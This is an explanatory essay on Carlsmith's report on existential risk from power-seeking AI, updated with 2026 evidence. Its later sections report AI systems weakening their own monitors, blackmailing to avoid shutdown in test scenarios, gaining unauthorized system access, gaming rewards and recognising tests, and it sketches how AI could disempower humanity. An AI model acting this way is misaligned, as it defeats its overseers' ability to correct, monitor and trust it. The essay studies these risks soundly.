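# Joe Carlsmith's 2021 Report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"

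## What does the report argue, and which AI systems is it about?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith on the possibility that people will build AI systems with the wrong objectives and permanently lose control of them. Carlsmith thinks this would very probably be an existential catastrophe, which he defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already set out this worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and other researchers had since revised or attacked it. Carlsmith contributed a complete argument in numbered premises and gave each a probability, so that critics could identify the premise they reject.

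Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. He joined the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) full-time at the beginning of 2019, by his own account in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He wrote the report for the funder's "Worldview Investigations" project, released a draft in April 2021, and put a version on the preprint server arXiv in 2022. The views in the report are his own, not Open Philanthropy's. He now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave.

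The argument runs as follows. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people and the world would bring about.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems of this kind that never seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
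4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and on a large scale, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise, assuming all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies these probabilities. In 2021 the result was about 5%. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to be alive then to see whether the claims were right.

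### The picture behind the premises

Humans have deliberately reshaped their surroundings far more than any other species. Carlsmith's examples are Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine. Something about human minds, combined with inherited culture and technology, seems to explain this, and human brains are far from any hard limit. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer can run at about two billion cycles a second. If intelligent agency is this powerful, then building agents much more intelligent than people is what Carlsmith calls "playing with fire".

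Carlsmith finds the comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggestive but far from airtight. Some writers argue that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because humans are smarter, so humans should think twice before building something smarter than themselves. But chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and never controlled the fate of mice. It is also not settled that intelligence best explains human dominance, since a lone human without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Carlsmith thinks it matters more that people will control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. The comparison is therefore a reason for caution, but not a basis for estimating a probability.

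The more specific threat is power-seeking. Power helps with most objectives, so agents with very different objectives may all tend to seek it (the hypothesis of instrumental convergence). In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, the record of a talk from March 2022, Carlsmith contrasts such agents with a nuclear meltdown. Contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or working against the people cleaning it up. A capable agent with the wrong objectives might try to spread and work against the people trying to contain it. An AI system that never seeks power can also do harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not resist correction.

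Carlsmith's argument does not assume that AI will go from modest to overwhelming ability in a very short time, that a single system will come to dominate the world, or that an advanced AI will act as a perfect maximizer of some mathematical "utility function". Earlier versions of the argument often relied on such assumptions, which critics found easy to reject. Carlsmith observes that humans have disempowered chimpanzees even though no single person or institution rules the world, and many rival AI systems could leave humans in a similar position. The argument therefore still applies if progress is gradual and many systems compete, although Carlsmith thinks a very rapid rise in capability would leave less time to correct mistakes.

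### APS systems

The argument concerns only systems with three properties, which Carlsmith abbreviates as APS: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. It may consist of many smaller systems working together, but it should come close to fully automating the task. This is a lower bar than "human-level AI" or superintelligence, since excelling in a few of these areas is enough. Carlsmith deliberately set it low because he wanted a condition that dangerous systems must meet, even though some systems that meet it would pose little threat. The low bar makes the first premise more likely to be true and the later ones less likely.

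Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The standard case is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. Carlsmith does not require any particular algorithm, as long as the system does something close enough to planning for an observer to predict its behavior on that basis. The objectives need not be long-term or constant, and the system may plan only when someone gives it a task. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, counts as a planner, but a forest fire does not, and neither does a thermostat, which uses no model of the world to choose among actions. GPT-3, the text-predicting model that OpenAI had released in 2020, was an unclear case. It might have been doing something like planning as it produced text, but an observer could not tell from the text alone. Writing an excellent business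 plan on request would not qualify unless the system generated the plan to advance an objective of its own.

A planner has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. Carlsmith's two test questions are what would happen if the system gained extra computing power and what would happen if it resisted being shut down. A strategically aware system could answer these about as well as a human can, and would use the same knowledge in making its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board.

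### Will such systems be possible, and will anyone want them?

Carlsmith put the first premise, that APS systems will be possible and financially feasible before 2070, at 65%. He calls this a subjective forecast and spends little time defending it. His evidence includes a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which starts from estimates of the computation in the human brain, extrapolates trends in machine learning, and gave a probability above 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070. The forecasting platform Metaculus had a median of 54% for human-machine parity by 2040. In a 2017 survey, AI experts gave a median above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording, that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. The same experts gave the full automation of labor by that date only 3% or 10%, so Carlsmith advises against putting much weight on their numbers.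 Most of these milestones are more demanding than APS. Machines that could do every task better than people could also plan better, for example. The forecasts are therefore better read as a lower bound on the premise's probability than as an estimate of it.

Carlsmith assigns 80% to the second premise, in which he uses the word "incentives" in a special sense. If people want tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood, then in his sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, there can be incentives to build APS systems even if nobody values planning or strategic awareness for its own sake.

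Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation. The reason he trusts most is that such systems would be useful. Running a company or a program of experiments seems to require choosing actions for their consequences, in a setting too complex and novel for much trial and error. Second, available techniques may favor such systems. The most efficient way to automate many tasks might be to train one general planner and adapt it to each, and a system trained on internet text is likely to learn about its strategic situation. Third, planning might arise as a byproduct of sophistication, so that a system optimized only to predict text ends up making plans internally without its designers knowing.

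The case against draws on the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Eric Drexler. Collections of narrow tools may end up performing most tasks, because translating languages or classifying proteins does not seem to require an agent, specialists often beat generalists, and the dangers of agents are a reason to build something else. Carlsmith takes this seriously, partly because arguments that machines must plan to do a task because humans do have often been wrong. But he also shows that dividing work among narrow systems offers less protection than it seems to. A company could replace its chief executive with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides them into sub-tasks. Together these would form an agentic planner, even though no component is trying to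 raise earnings. Humans could perform some of the steps as a check, though Carlsmith expects pressure to remove them as they become the slowest part of the process. His remaining 20% rests mainly on the chance that planning combined with strategic awareness is less useful than it seems.

### The three properties in late 2026

AI systems now come much closer to Carlsmith's definition than they did in 2021. His list includes scientific research, of which mathematics is a part, and on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In hacking, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of AI use inside the company, reports preliminary evidence that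 its Astra model may have "critical" cyber capabilities on the company's own risk scale.

AI research is less advanced. In November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

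| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure capability alone. Even if the results are taken at face value, the agents fail at more than half of such tasks, so they have not automated AI research.

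Current systems do speed up AI research. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours. But the pilot covered only one task and a person was involved throughout, while Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability requires systems that hardly need a person. Current systems meet that definition in parts of mathematics, which confers only modest power by itself. They may meet it in hacking, and they fall short in AI research.

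There is much less doubt that today's agents plan than there was about GPT-3. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes agents that work alone for minutes or hours, using software tools and revising their approach as they go. The natural way to predict what such an agent will do next is to ask what its task requires. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the length of the tasks that agents complete half the time had doubled about every seven months over six years. But Cognition finds that models still struggle to foresee the long-term consequences of their changes to code. The top score on its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a test of whether AI-written code meets the standards of a project's maintainers, was 45.5% at launch in October. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at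 least one human intervention. These limits on skill and foresight do not exclude agents from Carlsmith's definition, which includes plans that last only for a single task.

Strategic awareness is the hardest of the three to judge. Today's leading models, trained on large amounts of text, can discuss Carlsmith's two test questions about as well as an informed person. It is less certain whether they use that knowledge when they plan. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and in October it disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, as EconoTimes notes. An agent that weakens its own monitoring may understand what monitoring is for, or it may just be removing an obstacle to its task, without considering power.

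Still, the first premise allows until 2070, so only a very long stall in progress would make it false. Models can already plan and contain much of the relevant knowledge, and their capabilities are rising quickly, so the report's 65% now looks too low.

The second premise has held up even better. EconoTimes reports that by October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and said in a survey that they would rather lose 40% of their team's headcount than lose the agents. OpenAI sells these products and the survey question was hypothetical, so the figures are weak evidence about the wider economy. But the premise is about whether capable developers have reason to build such systems, and OpenAI is openly aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

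The division of labor also hasn't taken the form that the modular picture suggested. According to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, and some agents launch others to help them, so the parts are also planners. Nor has the company responded to danger by moving to safer kinds of system. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August over its possible cyber capabilities, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training workloads it tracked fell by 59% in a week, and extra work on its other models took up about 85% of the difference. The strongest remaining part of the counter-case is that humans still provide a check, because people at OpenAI set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

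## Why might such systems seek power, and why could that be hard to prevent?

Carlsmith's third premise is an engineering claim that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy. He gives it a 40% chance of being true if the first two premises hold.

### Misaligned behavior and power-seeking

Carlsmith calls unintended behavior "misaligned" only when it comes from a system's objectives. If a system built to make money on the stock market loses money because it wrongly expects a share price to rise, its designer didn't intend the loss, but the system was pursuing the right objective badly, so the behavior isn't misaligned. Carlsmith compares misaligned behavior to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. He has no rigorous test for telling a bad objective from a lack of skill, and he doubts that the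 line will always be sharp.

Misaligned behavior doesn't always involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns, A and B. During certain storms, a flaw in its objectives leads it to send electricity only to town A. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system isn't trying to gain or keep influence. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted the engineers who came to remove it from the grid.

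Carlsmith calls a system "PS-aligned" (PS for power-seeking) if it does not seek power in misaligned ways. A fully PS-aligned system meets this standard on every input that the laws of physics allow, while a practically PS-aligned system meets it on the inputs it will actually receive. Only inputs through the intended channels count, so a system can be PS-aligned even if it would seek power in misaligned ways after someone rewrote its internal parameters.

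The premise concerns practical PS-alignment, which requires only that a system not seek power in misaligned ways on the inputs it actually receives. It sets this weaker standard because a disposition to seize power does no harm if nothing triggers it. Practical PS-alignment is easier to achieve than full PS-alignment, because designers can either widen the range of inputs on which the system is safe or keep dangerous inputs away from it. Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but is much less sure that practical PS-alignment will be.

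### From a wrong objective to power

The instrumental convergence argument starts from an APS system that is already planning in pursuit of an objective its designers did not intend. More money, more computing power or freedom from interference would help with that objective, as with nearly any other. Because the system is strategically aware, it models the world well enough to recognize this. It chooses plans by how well they serve its objective, so it will tend to choose ones that gain or keep power when the opportunity arises, unless something in its objectives or its way of planning rules them out. Carlsmith presents this as an empirical hypothesis about what to expect by default, and allows that some systems could be exceptions.

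To illustrate why AI systems might seek power, Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, with no reward for touching the objects. Yet the hiders learned to barricade themselves in a room with blocks, the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp inside the room before the seekers could reach it. Controlling resources helped both teams, so training produced agents that controlled them. However, the world was very simple, it isn't clear how much planning the agents did, and no one was trying to discourage them from taking the objects.

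One objection is that many intelligent people show little interest in power. Carlsmith replies that this is largely because of their circumstances. Most people have roughly the same abilities as their peers, face laws and social pressure, and have moral scruples. Most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, but few devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, because the likely return on the effort is too low.

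Other critics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, attribute the human appetite for power to evolution, which AI systems will not share. But the argument is based on how useful power is to an agent, whatever its history, and not on human nature. The objection is stronger if it is about what developers can do, since they can penalize the power-seeking that evolution often rewarded.

Carlsmith thinks training might produce systems that never consider plans for gaining power, and says this would be great news. But such a system's model of the world would show how power would serve its objective, and its planning would have to ignore this every time, which he calls "a delicate dance". Ngo and colleagues argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that power-seeking often leads to results that earn reward, so penalizing it whenever someone notices may teach a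 system to seek power discreetly, or where monitoring is weak.

### Can mathematics settle it?

Carlsmith's argument is informal, but he points to a formal version of a similar one. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues study an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state *s* as

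Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, V\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from *s* onward by acting optimally, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only the reward the agent can still affect. The fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

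Their central result is that if the futures open from one state include a relabeled copy of the futures open from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. A companion theorem shows that, under similar conditions, keeping more options open tends to be optimal. To see why this matters for shutdown, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle permanently in state A or state B. Of the six ways to assign three different rewards to these three outcomes, two give shutdown the highest reward, and staying on is better in the other four. If the agent could settle in any of nine states by staying on, staying on would be better in nine-tenths of the possible assignments.

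Critics doubt that counting of this kind predicts anything about real systems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Shuffling his values would turn him into a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one, and adding blackmail and murder to his options does not make him more likely to commit a crime. Training likewise pushes an agent toward some values and away from others. Thorstad also replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Either adding Dreamland is an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or a sensible agent would see that its states are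 much alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to the agent's behavior.

The result also assumes that agents act optimally, but trained systems may not come close to maximizing their reward. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) therefore extend the approach in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* to agents that learn or even choose at random. Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

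In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many aims, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first. Gallow assigns an imaginary superintelligence random desires and asks which choices they would favor. He finds a bias toward leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but no general bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals, so even the bias toward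 keeping its desires is in dispute.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney concludes that this is true of most randomly chosen goals for agents that maximize expected utility, but that an observer who does not know an agent's goals often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power. The thesis is therefore little help in predicting what agents will do in many ordinary situations. It is more helpful when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

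These criticisms weaken the claim that almost any advanced agent would seek power, whatever its goals. They are less damaging to Carlsmith's version, which applies only to a system already planning in pursuit of a bad objective. The important question for that version is how often training produces such systems, which no theorem about random goals can settle. Thorstad's other main point, which is harder to answer, is that a system can be slightly misaligned, for instance by caring a little too much about green tea, without wanting anything for which it would disempower humanity. But the third premise requires only that some unintended power-seeking be hard to avoid. Thorstad's point most weakens the fourth and fifth premises, where the scale of the power-seeking matters.

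### Three ways to prevent it

Designers can try to control a system's objectives, capabilities, and circumstances. Carlsmith thinks some combination of these approaches may well work, but he finds a weakness in each.

Most alignment research concerns objectives. Designers rarely have a direct measure of what they want, so they train on a proxy that usually correlates with it. When OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, it rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to collect more points by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. Human approval is also a proxy. An AI system that people rated on grasping an object learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Mistakes like these are easy to correct in weak systems. They become harder to foresee as systems find strategies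 that people would not have thought of, and the ability to find such strategies is also what makes advanced AI useful.

Even a perfect measure of success would not ensure that a system pursues the intended objective, because machine learning searches for a system that scores well and does not write the objective into it. For example, if developers train a system to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows. In a maze where the arrow is somewhere else, it will then competently go to the wrong place. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans want sex and status, and they use birth control.

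Giving systems short-term objectives might help prevent power-seeking, because a system whose objectives extend only an hour ahead has little reason to deceive people now for an advantage next year. But people want factories and companies to run for years, so they will want systems with longer-term objectives. Training on tasks with many steps may also produce long-term objectives, even if no one asked for them.

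Developers could also limit what a system can do. A system that excels at one kind of cancer research but is poor at hacking and persuasion seems much safer than one that excels at everything, and might be just as good at finding a cure. But generality is useful, which is why people carry one phone instead of a separate camera, flashlight and microphone. A narrow system can also be dangerous if its specialty is breaking into computers and copying itself. Scaling is a greater problem, because developers have strong reasons to make their best systems more capable, and a safety method that depends on weakness stops working when they do. They could ask today's safe systems to devise safety methods for more capable ones, but today's systems might not find an adequate method either.

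People manage one another largely by controlling circumstances. Someone who hires a contractor can pay for the work, keep the company bank account out of reach, and rely on the law to deter theft, even if the contractor does not share their goals. Designers could likewise deny a system internet access, or make sure that cooperation serves its goals better than cheating. But a contractor who was a brilliant hacker could get around such controls, so the controls on AI systems would have to improve as the systems do, perhaps with help from other AI.

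### What makes AI different from bridges and planes

Engineers have made many dangerous technologies safe, usually after some accidents. Carlsmith gives three reasons why this may be harder with APS systems.

Engineers choose a machine learning system's structure and training process, but the resulting system is largely opaque to them, unlike a bridge, which they design part by part using physics they understand. Even if they understood how the system worked, they might not be able to predict its behavior if it thinks of options no human would consider. Researchers have recently learned a good deal from the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but that source is becoming less reliable. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down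 its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A second difficulty is that an AI system, unlike a plane, might try to appear safer than it is when tested. A system with bad objectives and strategic awareness could have reason to behave well until people deploy it. Carlsmith describes a rudimentary case from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from replicating faster over time, so he measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and "play dead" there. When Ofria randomized the environment's inputs, they evolved to play dead only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test.

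Today's models can often recognize a test. In May 2026 Anthropic used a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text, and found that Claude registered that it was being evaluated in 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Claude rarely mentioned this in its written reasoning. A model that recognizes a test may behave no differently, but its good results are harder to trust. One countermeasure is to alter a model's internal activity so that it is less aware of being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Anthropic researchers have done this with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

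The last difficulty is that the harm from a mistake could keep growing, which would leave much less room for trial and error. When a plane crashes, the damage stops and engineers can learn from the wreck. Carlsmith thinks a capable system seeking power would be more like an escaped virus that keeps spreading, since it could copy itself and become harder to stop as it gained influence.

### Why only 40%?

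Carlsmith goes no higher than 40% partly because practical PS-alignment depends on a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances together, and people will have some control over all three. He finds it plausible that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training "goes a long way".

Carlsmith is also unsure about the comparison in the premise. A dangerous system must also look attractive to deploy, and one that tries to seize power during testing does not. A system could hide its intentions, but only if it cares about being deployed, expects to gain enough from deployment, and evades people watching for such deception. He considers this a fairly specific pattern and doesn't know how common it will be. Developers might still deploy a dangerous system because they overestimate their control over it, or because they knowingly accept the risk.

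### What experiments have found since

When Carlsmith wrote, there was little evidence about any of this from advanced systems, and there was not much more two years later. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Rose Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, as the racing boat did. Examples of systems learning the wrong goal from a correct measure, as in the maze, were few and open to interpretation. Hadshar found no public example of an AI system seeking power in a misaligned way.

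That last finding is out of date. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The scenarios were contrived, and a member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), said the point was to have results vivid enough to make the risk real to policymakers. The results show that models can behave this way, but are weak evidence of how often they would. In 2026, however, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, with their usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Carlsmith's list of power-seeking behaviors includes unauthorized access, even when, as here, the system seems to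 have sought it only to finish a job.

Researchers have also begun to test Carlsmith's hope that training can remove such behavior. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved across three fictional scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They compared several kinds of training:

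| Training | Misbehavior in the three scenarios |
|---|---|
| None of the added training | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |

They then tried examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice but never has to act itself. These examples worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

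The model trained on advice also did better on a broader alignment assessment, whereas training on dilemmas similar to the test had not reduced misbehavior in separate audits. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

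The same work weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will badly misread their goals, and notes that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to give everyone tumors for the sake of research. But Carlsmith expects such systems to understand what people want, and worries that they might not pursue it. A good answer in conversation is also weak evidence of what a model will do when it can act. Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent.

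However, their results are an imperfect measure of Claude's intentions. They think the model treated the scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. It misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Tests can therefore exaggerate misalignment as well as miss it.

Evidence is mixed on how much better training can help. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten categories of failure, such as deception, and for each one found training that improved the target benchmarks without making the models less capable. But Kutasov and colleagues had already shown that a score on the target can improve without the wider problem being fixed, and Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan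 Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

Sonnet 4.5 is a small example of what the third premise predicts. The obvious fix produced an excellent test score and made the model attractive to release, but much of the misbehavior remained. This makes the 40% estimate look somewhat low. The best argument against a much higher one is that the fix that worked better needed far less data. It was hard to discover, but developers who know about it can use it with little effort, at least until they build systems on which it no longer works.

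## Why would anyone deploy them, and could people regain control?

Carlsmith recognizes that he must explain why anyone would release unsafe APS systems, even if safe ones are very hard to build. If engineers could not make planes safe, for example, people would stop flying, and few would die in crashes. Similarly, a house-cleaning robot that killed cats would not sell. Failures are also expensive for manufacturers. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in canceled orders. Carlsmith therefore expects developers to hold back systems that plainly misbehave. He worries about systems that perform so well in testing that developers would give up a great deal by holding them back.

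### The decision to deploy

By deployment Carlsmith means the point at which a system leaves the laboratory and gains influence in the world, even if only through people who follow its advice. In his simple model, the decision depends on what the developers believe about the system's safety and on what they stand to gain or lose. Let *p* be the probability they assign to its seeking power in unintended ways. In symbols, his model makes deployment worth

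(1 − *p*) × *B* + *p* × (*b* − *C*)

*B* is what the developers gain from a safe system, such as profit, prestige, a cure for a disease or a lead over a rival. *b* is what they would still gain from an unsafe one, which might earn money for years before causing trouble. *C* is the harm they would suffer if the unsafe system failed.

Developers may underestimate *p*. But even if they estimate it correctly, they can impose a huge risk on everyone else, because *C* includes only the losses they care about. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe system would earn a company $10 billion, while an unsafe one would earn nothing and cost the company $100 billion. If the chance of failure is 1%, deployment is worth about $8.9 billion to the company. If a failure would cost the world $10 trillion, the same decision carries an expected loss of $100 billion for the world.

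Carbon emissions work in a similar way, since emitters don't bear most of the damage they cause. Carlsmith notes one difference: an AI catastrophe could also kill the people who caused it. But one more deployment may add little to the total risk, and people have often risked their lives for power, glory or a cause. Competition makes matters worse, because a developer who would have spent another year on safety may cut it short to stay ahead, and its rivals may then do the same. This isn't inevitable, since regulation and legal liability seem to have kept drug companies' safety standards from collapsing even though those companies also race to be first.

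The risk also grows with the number of developers. Even if most are careful, a few may be overconfident or care little about harm to others. Those who spend less on safety may also improve their systems faster, so the least cautious developers could end up with the most powerful systems. Carlsmith acknowledges, however, that the developers with the most money and talent may tend to be more responsible.

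Carlsmith illustrates how hard it would be to resist using a useful AI system by imagining that scientists engineer chimpanzees much more intelligent than humans. They keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimps can design vaccines, clean energy technology and military strategies, but they do not care about helping people and would seize power if that got them more food and entertainment. Then a pandemic begins, and the chimps could quickly design a vaccine. Other people want the chimps' help to win a Senate race or make a billion dollars, and anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. The chimps may cooperate at first, but each new use gives them more influence and more chances to take power.

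In this example, people may use the chimps even though they know the chimps are dangerous. But the example assumes that the chimps have selfish aims that people cannot remove. The third premise concerns whether the same will be true of AI systems.

Deception would make the decision harder still. A system might behave well in tests only to get deployed, and it might also appeal to people's concern for its welfare. Developers will look for such tricks, and will probably catch clumsy ones in early systems. But Carlsmith points out that it is much easier to catch a child in a lie than to catch an adult who is far smarter than you.

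### A trillion dollars of damage

The fourth premise is that some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. Carlsmith gives it a 65% probability. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The Chernobyl disaster cost roughly $770 billion, and by one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

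The probability is high because it assumes the earlier premises, including that people have strong incentives to build these systems and that dangerous ones are much easier to build than safe ones. Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to use the dangerous systems anyway and to put pressure on the rest, and he is pessimistic about international coordination. The damage is also added up across all systems, so no single system has to cause an extreme amount. That partly answers Thorstad's point that a slightly misaligned system might never seek to disempower humanity.

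On the other side, Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures first, so the premise holds only if people respond to them badly. The systems might be too limited, or plan over too short a period, to do so much harm. Companies and governments also have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on this scale.

### From damage to disempowerment

Carlsmith assigns only a 40% probability to the fifth premise, that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The world could recover from a trillion dollars of damage, and a system that seeks power may fail to gain it.

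An APS system trying to gain power would not necessarily be good at everything. It could outperform any single researcher and still be weaker than a large organization with the best available tools, including AI systems that people can trust. To improve itself, it may need more computing power, data and slow physical experiments. A modern chip factory costs billions of dollars, and factories and laboratories are hard to hide. Any hacking would have to get past the security in use at the time, rather than that of 2021.

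A power-seeking AI system would also have advantages. Copies of it might coordinate better than any human group. Automated factories and weapons would be easier to take over than those that need people to run them, and the system could pay, persuade or blackmail people to do the work that still needed humans. It might gain most of its power peacefully, by selling services that people want.

Carlsmith describes a world in which nearly all the most capable AI systems seek power in unintended ways and drive most scientific and economic growth. Humans could lose control of this world even if the systems competed fiercely and none defeated all its rivals. Some systems might behave well for years because open rebellion was too risky, then stop once others had weakened human institutions. People might agree to share power with systems they could no longer remove, but Carlsmith doubts this arrangement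 would last, because the systems would still have reason to seek more power.

Faster AI progress would leave less time to correct mistakes and would turn a lead of a few months into a larger advantage, but Carlsmith's argument does not depend on it. Writers on AI risk often discuss "take-off", the transition from AI somewhat better than today's to AI that is far more capable. Carlsmith separates several claims about take-off that people tend to treat as one. It might be fast, or faster than past trends predict. It might leave one group far ahead of the others. AI might drive its own progress, perhaps through a single system that repeatedly improves itself. Any of these could happen without the others.

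### Warning shots

If progress is gradual, people should see problems while systems are still weak enough to correct. Carlsmith calls early, correctable cases of misaligned power-seeking "warning shots". Ben Garfinkel has argued that such signs should appear well before a catastrophe, and that developers would presumably not keep building systems that failed so alarmingly. Carlsmith agrees that warnings could lead to recalls, new laws and even global bans. Countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several accidents, perhaps more than they should have, and people have refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

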